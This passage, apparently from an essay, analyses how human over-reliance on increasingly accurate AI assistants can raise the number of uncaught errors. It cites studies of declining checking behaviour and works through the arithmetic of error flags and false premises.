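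A small improvement could do harm, though. If the error rate fell only from 5% to 4% and people stopped checking, uncaught errors would rise from 3.4% to 4%. People would have to overreact to the improvement, which is possible because few can tell a 5% error rate from a 4% one. In this example, any new error rate below 3.4% would leave users with fewer uncaught errors, even if they stopped checking.

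There is some evidence that people check less as their trust grows. In the experiment with online videos, fewer participants watched the relevant part after two rounds of honest answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential study in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On its general knowledge questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model has not learned, so it offers less protection as models improve.

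The simple formula treats all errors as equally harmful. Better training will probably remove the obvious errors first and leave those that are close to the truth, which readers are worst at noticing. People may also use a more reliable assistant for more important decisions. The owner, for example, might never have asked a 2023 chatbot about a $10,000 claim. Both points suggest that the harm will fall more slowly than the error rate, though neither shows that better models do more harm overall.

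Flags can have a similar side effect, because readers may take a missing flag as a sign that a premise is safe. Suppose a model flags 60% of false premises and 4% of true ones, and 5% of all premises are false. A flagged premise would be false 44% of the time, so the flag would be worth acting on. An unflagged premise would still be false about 2% of the time, which is more than three times the rate at which the owner's $50 call to a lawyer pays for itself, so she should call about her filing deadline even if the assistant has not flagged it.
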